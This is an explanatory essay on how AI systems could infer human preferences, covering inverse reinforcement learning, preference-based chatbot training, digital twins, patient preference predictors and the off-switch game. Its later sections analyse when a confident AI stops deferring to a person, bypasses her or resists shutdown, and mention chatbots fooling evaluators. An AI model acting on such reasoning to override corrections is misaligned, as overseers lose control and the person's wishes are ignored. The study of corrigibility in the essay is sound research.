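The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) doubts that anyone can say which physical systems have preferences or where in those systems they are. If behaviour is the only test, every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium has apparently satisfied them. The likelihood in Bayes' theorem rules out many such cases. A stone's position at the bottom of a valley is not evidence that it wanted to be there, because almost any object would have rolled there too.

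Evolution is a harder case because it behaves enough like an agent that one could describe it as wanting more DNA, yet hardly anyone feels obliged to spend resources on copying DNA for evolution's sake. niplav also worries about counting the preferences of beings who might come to exist. The being that most strongly prefers existing might look like a web of diamond the size of a bacterium, and an AI that counted such preferences would have reason to make as many of these beings as it could. A formula that sums over every structure that ever exists seems vulnerable to this problem.

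Even in humans, niplav points out, it is hard to say which computation in the brain is the preference. Economists often infer preferences from choices instead. But if people always do what best satisfies their own preferences, no choice can count as a mistake. To find unsatisfied preferences, an estimator needs some account of how people make mistakes.

### One set of letters, three explanations

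Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could learn that account from behaviour too. They assumed the AI knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. The AI then has to split the behaviour into a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and lapses. A split fits if p(R) is the observed behaviour.

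Suppose a resident of the valley street writes to the government every week to oppose the road. She may want quiet and be acting sensibly, she may want traffic but always act against her own wishes, or she may want nothing and write the letters mechanically. All three explanations predict the same letters, but an AI that believed she wanted traffic would build the road.

The algebra of the self-defeating resident takes one line. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

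(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

and her opposite wants and opposite competence cancel out. In fact any reward function fits any behaviour, since one can always pair it with a planner that ignores it. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that an AI in this position cannot play safe either. Whatever it does, on some reward function that fits the evidence its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

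When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds little more than two minus signs, so the sensible resident and the self-defeating one are almost equally simple. The clockwork resident is simpler still, because her program contains the behaviour and almost nothing else. A sensible explanation must also record how far each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is therefore longer, but they have not proved this and label it a conjecture.

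They conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, premises about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no observation can supply. Oesterheld's formula already contains one, because its likelihood refers to an approximately rational chooser. This rules out the self-defeating resident before any evidence is considered. Without that assumption, the resident's possible preferences could cancel out. If the formula gave equal probability to quiet being worth 10 to her and to it being worth −10, her welfare on a quiet street would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

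Almost everybody would prefer the assumption of rationality to its opposite, but the AI can't use that preference to justify the assumption, because it needs the assumption to find out what anyone prefers. So the objective includes at least one standard other than preference satisfaction from the start, and a critic who disputes that standard is not simply ignoring people's preferences.

### Angels, coffee and brains

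Some critics reply that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics, which nobody thinks is hopeless. Physicists split what they observe into laws of nature and initial conditions, and they could do so absurdly by having no laws and writing the whole of history into the initial conditions.

Stuart Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who adopted it would lose nothing, because it makes the same predictions as general relativity. Two explanations of a person's behaviour may also make the same predictions, but an AI that maximises the preferences in one may do terrible things by the standard of the other. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee, who may want the coffee or may wish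 she could wake up without it. One could equally claim that people who have never tried heroin want it and are making a mistake by not taking it, since they would seek it out once they had tried it.

The conjecture is a weaker point in the argument. Human behaviour comes from brains that evolved to pursue things, so the shortest program that generates it might contain goals and planning. A search for the simplest explanation would then find the sensible one first. This may be true, though nobody has settled it. Even if it is, the self-defeating explanation would be almost as simple. On Solomonoff's prior, a program two bits longer is still a quarter as probable, which is a narrow margin for deciding whether someone loves or hates traffic.

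Armstrong and Mindermann let their AI see only behaviour, whereas a structure in Oesterheld's sense includes every cell of the brain, which might help more. If neuroscientists found one circuit that stores a person's goals and another that plans how to reach them, the sensible explanation of her behaviour would look much better than its rivals. They would still need a reason to call the first circuit's contents her goals, but that decision would be far less arbitrary than choosing whether her reward function has a plus or minus sign.

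Armstrong went further in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, arguing that a person's preferences are an interpretation of that person rather than a fact about them. The interpretation feels natural, on his view, because evolution gave people similar machinery for reading one another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which one treats a thing as a rational agent to predict what it will do. Oesterheld's formula reverses this by inferring a thing's preferences from what it does. Armstrong argued that the interpretation that best predicts people's behaviour may be a poor guide to what one should do for them.

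### What more evidence can settle

The problem remains even when people are rational apart from random slips. Machine learning researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on what the AI does with the inferred reward function.

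Scale is a good example. Armstrong and Mindermann call the arbitrary scale of a reward function unproblematic, which is true for one person but not for a sum over many. The standard model of noisy choice appears to offer a way out. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists and computer scientists arrived at the same version of it independently. The probability of choosing an action a is

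P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

where Q(a) is the long-run value of the action, σ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If a resident picks a quiet flat over a noisy one 88 per cent of the time, the difference in value is 2σ. With σ at 1, quiet is worth 2 units to her. With σ at 2, it is worth 4. Her choices show only the ratio, so an AI can't tell a resident who cares a great deal but chooses erratically from one who cares half as much and chooses carefully.

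Behaviour also leaves open which part of an activity a person values. Suppose a woman walks to the park every day and sits there. The walk may be worth 0 to her and the sitting 1, or the walk 1 and the sitting 0. As long as the walk always ends at the park, both explanations predict the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule that behaviour fixes rewards only up to a "potential", in effect a bonus for arriving somewhere that the person gives back on leaving. If the new road cuts off the park and the walk ends at a fence, the first explanation implies that she has lost everything she went out for, and the second that she has lost nothing. An AI that plans roads changes people's surroundings in this way, so it cannot assume the ambiguity is harmless.

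Watching people in more than one environment helps reveal their preferences. If the park closes for a month and the woman stops walking, she probably went there to sit. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) builds on this idea. Its learner puts the agent it observes into different environments and tries to learn only as much of the reward function as its own decisions require. A government can't build both roads to see what people do, but it can look at towns that already have one.

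Partial knowledge of preferences is often enough in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters that estimated route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. It accounts for traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, much as the commuters in the valley do. Recommending a route on existing roads requires only a good guess at which one a driver would choose, but deciding whether to build a road requires knowing how much each driver would gain, which a prediction of their choice doesn't provide.

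Researchers usually get a single answer by adding a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) picks the one that most separates the observed behaviour from a baseline known or assumed to be much worse. This is sensible engineering, and the assumption about the baseline is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

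### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these methods need a model of how wants lead to actions, and the usual models of humans are false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a model can be before it leads to a wrong reward function. Small errors can be enough, such as a slight error about how steeply a person discounts the future. Most models assume that people discount at a constant rate, which experiments contradict. Leaving out a fact, such as whether a family on the valley street can afford to move, also causes errors, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains in general terms.

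Other results are more encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors, but better models reduced them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if some reward function close to the true one explains a person's behaviour, the reward function an AI learns will work about as well in new surroundings as the person's own behaviour does. This result covers small mistakes, but not the self-defeating resident, whose behaviour fits the opposite of what she wants.

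People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that her choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as the best one, the observer can learn her favourite genre but not how she values the rest. This is a serious gap for the weighted sum, because the AI may have to give her her second choice so that somebody else can have their first. The observer can learn much more by assuming a particular pattern of noise in her choices and fixing the total of her scores for the genres in advance.

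The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want, and a short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows why this might be necessary. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person's behaviour, but the best action differs between them. Any procedure that relies only on those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, and more records of the same sort won't help. Reliable statements of preference could distinguish the worlds, but treating them as reliable requires an assumption about the person. The resident who longs for traffic and defeats all her own wishes would tell the AI that she wants quiet. To take anyone at their word, the AI must assume that people generally know what they want and try to say it. That assumption is mild by comparison, though even the order of survey questions can change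 the values people report.

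## Language models that predict what people want

The companies that build chatbots already rely on what people say they prefer. They show someone two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on many such choices. Researchers have also given language models, the programs behind chatbots, long descriptions of particular people and told them to answer survey questions as those people would. These systems are the closest existing things to the estimator, and some have been tested by comparing their predictions with real answers.

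### How a choice becomes a score

Developers call training on choices reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It assumes that the chance of someone picking answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of the noisy-choice formula that economists use to model how people choose flats and routes. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For example, if 75 people in 100 pick A over B, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The developers then adjust the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how much its writing changes.

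Suppose 51 people gain 1 unit of preference satisfaction from A and nothing from B, while 49 people gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If they all pick what they prefer, A wins by 51 votes to 49, even though A gives a total of 51 units and B gives 490. The reward model puts A ahead by 0.04, which measures only how evenly people split, not how strongly they prefer one option. Asking the same people again would not help, because they would vote the same way.

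Real people are less consistent, which helps a little, because someone who barely cares will sometimes pick the option that is worse for them. If each person's choices follow the formula, with their own gains in place of the scores, those who gain 1 from A pick it 73 per cent of the time, and those who gain 10 from B pick it almost always. On average B then wins by 63 votes to 37, as it should. But if all the gains are five times as large, even the people who care least pick A more than 99 per cent of the time, and A wins again with 50.7 votes in 100. Choices show how much people care only if people sometimes make mistakes, and in this example they make too few for B to win once the smaller gain exceeds about 3.9.

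### What the votes can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get. It defines a training method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. In the example of the 51 and the 49, picking A gives a ratio of 490/51, or about 9.6.

They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use β for how reliably a difference in utility shows up in a person's choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

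(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. At β = 10 the best possible guarantee is a factor of 5, even with infinitely many comparisons.

An example with 21 people and a long list of options shows why. One person gets 1 unit from option *a* and nothing from any other option, while the other twenty get nothing from *a* and 0.01 units from each of the rest. At β = 10, the first person votes for *a* almost every time, but the twenty barely care, so each votes against it only 52.5 per cent of the time. The expected vote for *a* against any rival is therefore 1 + 20 × 0.475 = 10.5 out of 21. Votes between any two rivals also split evenly on average, so every comparison looks like a coin toss, even though *a* gives a total of 1 unit and each rival gives 0.2.

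A reward model can do worse than this. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can reach at least about β when the chatbot can give any answer, and can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its old way of writing. In their example, most people love answer *c*, slightly like *a* and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority wants only *b*. Both *a* and *b* usually lose to *c*, but *b* loses slightly less often because of the minority's votes. If nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, *b* gets a higher score than *a*. This does no harm while the chatbot can answer *c*. But if it hardly ever gave that answer before training and has to stay close to its old way of writing, it is left with *a* and *b*, and it picks *b*, which almost nobody wants.

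A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in head-to-head votes. But with only two answers, that mixture is the majority's choice, so the method also picks A when the 51 and the 49 vote consistently.

These results concern the worst possible population, and a real chatbot may lose far less. They also assume a common scale for everyone's utilities, which the two archangels could not agree on. So even an AI given a common scale could fail to find the best option from people's votes.

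### Asking how much, and asking in words

The obvious fix is to ask people how much they care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) begins with a proof that choices alone are not enough even for a single person. For example, two chatbots might differ on two requests, with the first avoiding a dangerous medical error on one and the second writing in a better style on the other. Someone who cares more about medicine and someone who cares more about style would make the same choice on each request, so any method that uses only those choices must recommend the same chatbot to both and will be wrong about one of them.

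They therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. In one experiment, two chatbots differed on only three requests, few enough for people to judge each chatbot as a whole. Training on the payments picked the chatbot the person preferred 90 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment method was right 92 per cent of the time and the choice method 33 per cent. Naming an amount took people only 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing, though they did not actually have to pay.

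This is good evidence that people can report intensity, but it doesn't provide the weights for the sum. Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy one party, the chatbot's developer, and set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences. To put the figures on one scale, they suggest dividing each person's payments by how much that person's payments vary. Suppose Ann offers $1 for one improvement and $3 for another, and Bob offers $10 and $30. After the division, their figures are the same. That is right if Bob is just richer but wrong if he cares ten times as much, and the dollar amounts don't show which is the case.

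People can also say what they want in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines 1,500 short instructions for an ideal AI, which English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote for an earlier survey called PRISM. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. People who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others objected to censorship and wanted the AI to share knowledge even if it was unpopular.

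Other requests conflict. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails, such as refusals to discuss dangerous subjects, 65 per cent wanted them, 23 per cent objected and the rest had mixed feelings. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness or care, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Many requests came with conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it. People cannot express these conditions by choosing between two answers.

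The percentages are rough, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, and someone who didn't mention truth in forty words may have taken it for granted. The study also found a conflict between accuracy and users' choices, which matters more for the objective. The researchers read 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. Of the 12 responses they found that made factual claims, 9 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. If such a user wants the truth, the false answer frustrates that preference whether or not she notices, so a reward model trained on her choice learns the wrong thing by the objective's own standard.

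### Models of particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's survey answers from interviews, without asking the survey questions. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's population, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to imitate that person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart.

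The model picked the participant's own answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for guessing. Participants matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the model's score for each person by that person's consistency gives an average of 85 per cent, the study's best-known figure. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political views scored 71 per cent on the same measure, so the interview added 14 points. Even after the researchers deleted a random four-fifths of each transcript, the score was 79 per cent.

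The interviews helped less with predicting behaviour. In games where people divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger, the model's errors were no smaller with an interview than without one. In five experiments on groups, the model and the human participants showed a clear effect in the same four, but the model's effects were larger every time, and nine times as large in an experiment on how power influences trust. Such errors are a problem for a weighted sum of preferences, which depends on sizes as well as directions.

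Newer tests have had less favourable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and put every question to both the people and their twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale.

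| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made predictions barely more accurate than 14 facts such as age and income did, and the difference may be due to chance. The correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who do too, improved but remained weak. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy barely does. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics may predict 3 for both, while twins given the 500 answers may predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the second pair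 puts the two people in the right order.

Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had an average correlation above 0.232.

### Averages and individuals

For the road, the AI needs only the total, not which resident minds the noise, so errors about individuals can cancel out. If the estimates for 1,000 commuters are each off by 1 unit in a random direction, the total is typically off by only about 32 units. But if every estimate is 0.35 units too high, the errors add up to 350.

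The twins have this second kind of error. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Peng and colleagues estimate that the average of all the twins is therefore about as informative as asking ten real people. Ten thousand twins would still have this error in their average, so asking ten thousand people would give a much more accurate one.

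Other systems do better on averages. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that predicts how a population's answers divide, without interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, matching its prediction to the real survey would mean moving about 5 people in every 100 to another answer, compared with about 3 for Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that had seen a few examples. These predictions are accurate enough to be useful to a government, but they don't show which of two neighbours would be miserable living beside a main road.

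Accuracy also differs between groups. In the study by Park and colleagues, a model given only demographic facts was 12 percentage points more accurate for the political group it predicted best than for the one it predicted worst. Using interviews cut the gap to 8 points. The twins were more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and higher incomes. If the valley street is poorer than the commuters' suburbs, the AI will predict the residents' preferences less accurately than the commuters', even though the residents have the most to lose.

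The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, because the model gave everyone answers close to its own typical one. This is a particular problem for the 49 people who gain 10 units from B, since an estimator that makes unusual people look ordinary will underestimate the preferences that should decide the choice.

One of the biases was that the twins' answers were more favourable to hiring algorithms than those of the people they stood for, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. An AI that relied on the twins to decide how to act would overestimate how happy people are to leave things to AI.

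### Patients who cannot answer

A doctor treating one patient can't rely on errors cancelling out. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with S, a married woman of 26 who suffers a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want it to continue. If 70 per cent of women like S would refuse the feeding, a prediction based on that figure would still be wrong for three in ten of them. A personalised predictor would instead estimate what S herself would have chosen.

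Doctors usually ask a relative to decide as the patient would, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reviews studies of relatives' predictions, puts their median agreement with patients at 71 per cent, with the middle half of the results between 64 and 75 per cent. Random guessing would agree half the time on a yes-or-no choice. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues for a predictor, citing relatives' poor record and the strain of making such decisions.

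A predictor does not have to be very good to beat 71 per cent, but even a score of 100 per cent would only show that it can predict what people say in advance about a condition they have never been in. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies with 19,526 pairs of answers. In all of them, researchers asked patients who could still speak to imagine a coma or a stroke and say what treatment they would want, then asked a relative to guess the answer. Researchers cannot ask patients what they want once they are in a coma.

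*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for relatives. Twenty-one supported using a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had decided by what was best for the patient, not by what the patient would have chosen. This is an external critique, and a more accurate predictor would not answer it. Even supporters commonly thought that the relative should decide how to use the prediction. Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The twins' uneven accuracy makes the fear of bias reasonable.

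### Predictions with nothing to check them

All these tests compare a prediction with something a person later says or chooses. Developers can hold back some of the votes between chatbot answers and see whether the reward model predicts them. Researchers compared the digital twins' answers with those their human counterparts then gave. Such a check can go wrong, for instance if the AI has influenced the answer it predicts, but it can show that an estimate was mistaken. For many of the parties the road affects, there is no such answer to check against.

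A baby on the valley street can't fill in a survey. The government could ask her in twenty years, but growing up with or without the road might affect whether she wants quiet. Her answer would show what she wants as an adult but wouldn't settle what to count for her now. Her parents can speak for her in the meantime, as relatives do for S, but they are also making a prediction, so if the AI agrees with them, that doesn't show that either prediction is correct.

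If the deer on the hill move away from the traffic, that is some evidence of what they prefer, but the behaviour is ambiguous and the deer can never explain it in words. There is even less evidence of what people not yet born prefer. A survey in fifty years' time would reach the people born after the AI picked its route, but not those who would have been born if it had picked the other route.

A milder version of the problem arises when ordinary adults face something new. A resident who has always lived on a quiet street can only predict how much she would mind a main road. A twin that reproduces her answer reproduces that prediction, which may be wrong.

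The twin studies suggest that an estimator which does well where people can check it may do worse where they can't. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment on it. When Peng and colleagues tested the same tendency with a new design, the twins did not show it. The twins had probably learned the famous result from their training text, so reproducing it was poor evidence of how they would handle a choice that nobody had written about.

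## Assistance games: an AI that treats correction as evidence

The systems that predict people's answers make their estimates before any action begins. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed an AI that keeps estimating what people want while it works, partly from their reactions to its plans. If a person tries to stop something it has started, it learns something about what she wants. Russell argues that an AI that is unsure of its objective will be easier to control and more willing to defer.

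*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the design's three principles: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Applied to everyone, the first principle is the objective of preference utilitarianism, but nearly all the mathematics concerns one AI and one person.

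### A game in which only one player knows the score

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. Each turn starts from a state s of the world. The human takes an action aᴴ, the robot takes an action aᴿ, and both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The symbol θ stands for the human's preferences, which only she can see. A transition rule gives the chance of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Both players try to maximise the expected value of

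Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

where t numbers the turns. The robot starts with a prior over θ and revises it by Bayes' theorem whenever the human acts:

P(θ | aᴴ) ∝ P(aᴴ | θ) · P(θ)

The term P(aᴴ | θ) models how a person with preferences θ would behave. It contains the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed no observation can supply.

Because the human knows that the robot is watching, she can teach it. Russell gives an example, in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, of a woman who values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she were working only for herself, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, because one of each is worth only $1.00. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, bringing the total value to $46.92. If she makes one of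 each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, bringing the total to $51. She gives up two cents to send a better signal, and an observer who assumed she was working only for herself would misread her choice.

The shared reward also removes one fault of training on people's choices. Under that training, a chatbot can score well by fooling its evaluator, as did the chatbots whose users picked the answers with the most mistakes. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, so the AI gains nothing by fooling her.

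For years researchers could solve only assistance games that were small, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a game based on Minecraft. The player sees the blueprint, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, but the assistant does not. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm ended up building almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The successful method trains a network to predict both the house and the player's next move, then plans by simulating what might follow.

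With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the player needed from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself.

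This is good evidence that an AI can learn from correction in a complicated setting. But the players had a blueprint, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, and the house affected nobody else. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training chatbots in a similar way, with messages as the moves and a second language model judging whether the user's task was done.

### The off switch

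An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human approve it or press the switch.

Suppose an AI manages the affairs of a resident of the valley street and receives an offer for her house. If she would like to leave, selling is worth +10 to her. If she wants to stay, it is worth −20. The AI thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she would like to leave. Selling without asking has an expected value of

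0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it asks, and she never errs, the sale goes ahead only when it is good for her, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the AI asks.

The same reasoning works at any level of confidence short of certainty. If the AI is 99 per cent sure that she wants to leave, selling at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human approves every good action and stops every bad one, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the AI thinks the action could be good or bad.

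People do make mistakes. Suppose the resident gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, whichever outcome she wants. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

which is still the best option. But at 99 per cent confidence, asking is worth

0.99 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.88

and selling is still worth 9.7, so the AI sells her house without asking. With these numbers it stops deferring once its confidence passes about 89 per cent.

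Her objection also changes the AI's estimate less when the AI is already confident. If it starts out 60 per cent sure that she wants to leave, a "no" lowers that probability to 27 per cent, and selling would then be worth about −12. If it starts out 99 per cent sure, the same "no" lowers the probability only to 96 per cent, and selling is still worth about 8.8. The AI treats her correction as evidence in both cases, but in the second it concludes that she has probably made a mistake.

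This is sometimes the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the advantage of deferring, Δ, when the AI's beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to defer when it is less certain or the human is more discerning. But if designers made the AI as uncertain as possible, it would be of little use.

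### Small errors, private knowledge and hard choices

An AI can have reason to stop asking a human who is only slightly unreliable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, he does better by not asking.

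People mislead each other about what they want far more often than that, and sometimes mislead themselves. Neth notes that an AI that ruled this out would understand people badly. He also separates learning from deferring, which the original argument treated as nearly the same. Rob never does worse by listening to Alice and then deciding for himself, but he may listen, hear her refuse and book the hotel anyway. Even Rob's willingness to listen depends on his maximising expected utility and being sure that he will update his beliefs correctly. An AI designed to be especially wary of bad outcomes might avoid evidence because it might be misleading.

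The theorem assumes, too, that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. The AI can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of her operating system, while only she knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely:

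| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should approve only when she has the new version, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. So the best policy sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI. If the AI could tell her which code it has, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the AI defer less.

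Other apparent mistakes arise when a person cannot rank the options. The resident may be unable to rank a quiet house far from her daughter against a noisy one nearby. If the AI forces her to choose, she may answer differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to an AI that assumes she can rank everything. In the house example, an AI that thought she erred two times in five would stop asking once it was 75 per cent confident, instead of 89 per cent. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people's preferences be incomplete, so that a person can answer "I can't choose".

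They propose a different remedy for shutdown itself, which is to give lexical priority to the instruction to shut down. No amount of success at a task could then outweigh the instruction, just as no later letter can move a word beginning with B ahead of one beginning with A in a dictionary. Ordinary utility numbers cannot represent this ranking, for the same reason that they cannot represent the preferences of the parent who refuses any added risk to a child. Lexical priority would solve the problem of the overconfident AI if the AI had learned the priority correctly. But it also abandons much of the original idea, since the AI would obey because the instruction outranks everything else, whether or not it learned anything from the instruction.

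### Fully updated deference

An AI that learns from a person usually becomes more confident about what she wants, so the case for deferring to her may weaken as the AI improves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research proposal, points out that an efficient solution to the game may be for the human to communicate her preferences to the AI, after which both optimise for them. Correction then has no further role.

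Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI whose method of inferring what people want is badly flawed. The AI is certain that they want the universe filled with office supplies, and is unsure only whether they want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off.

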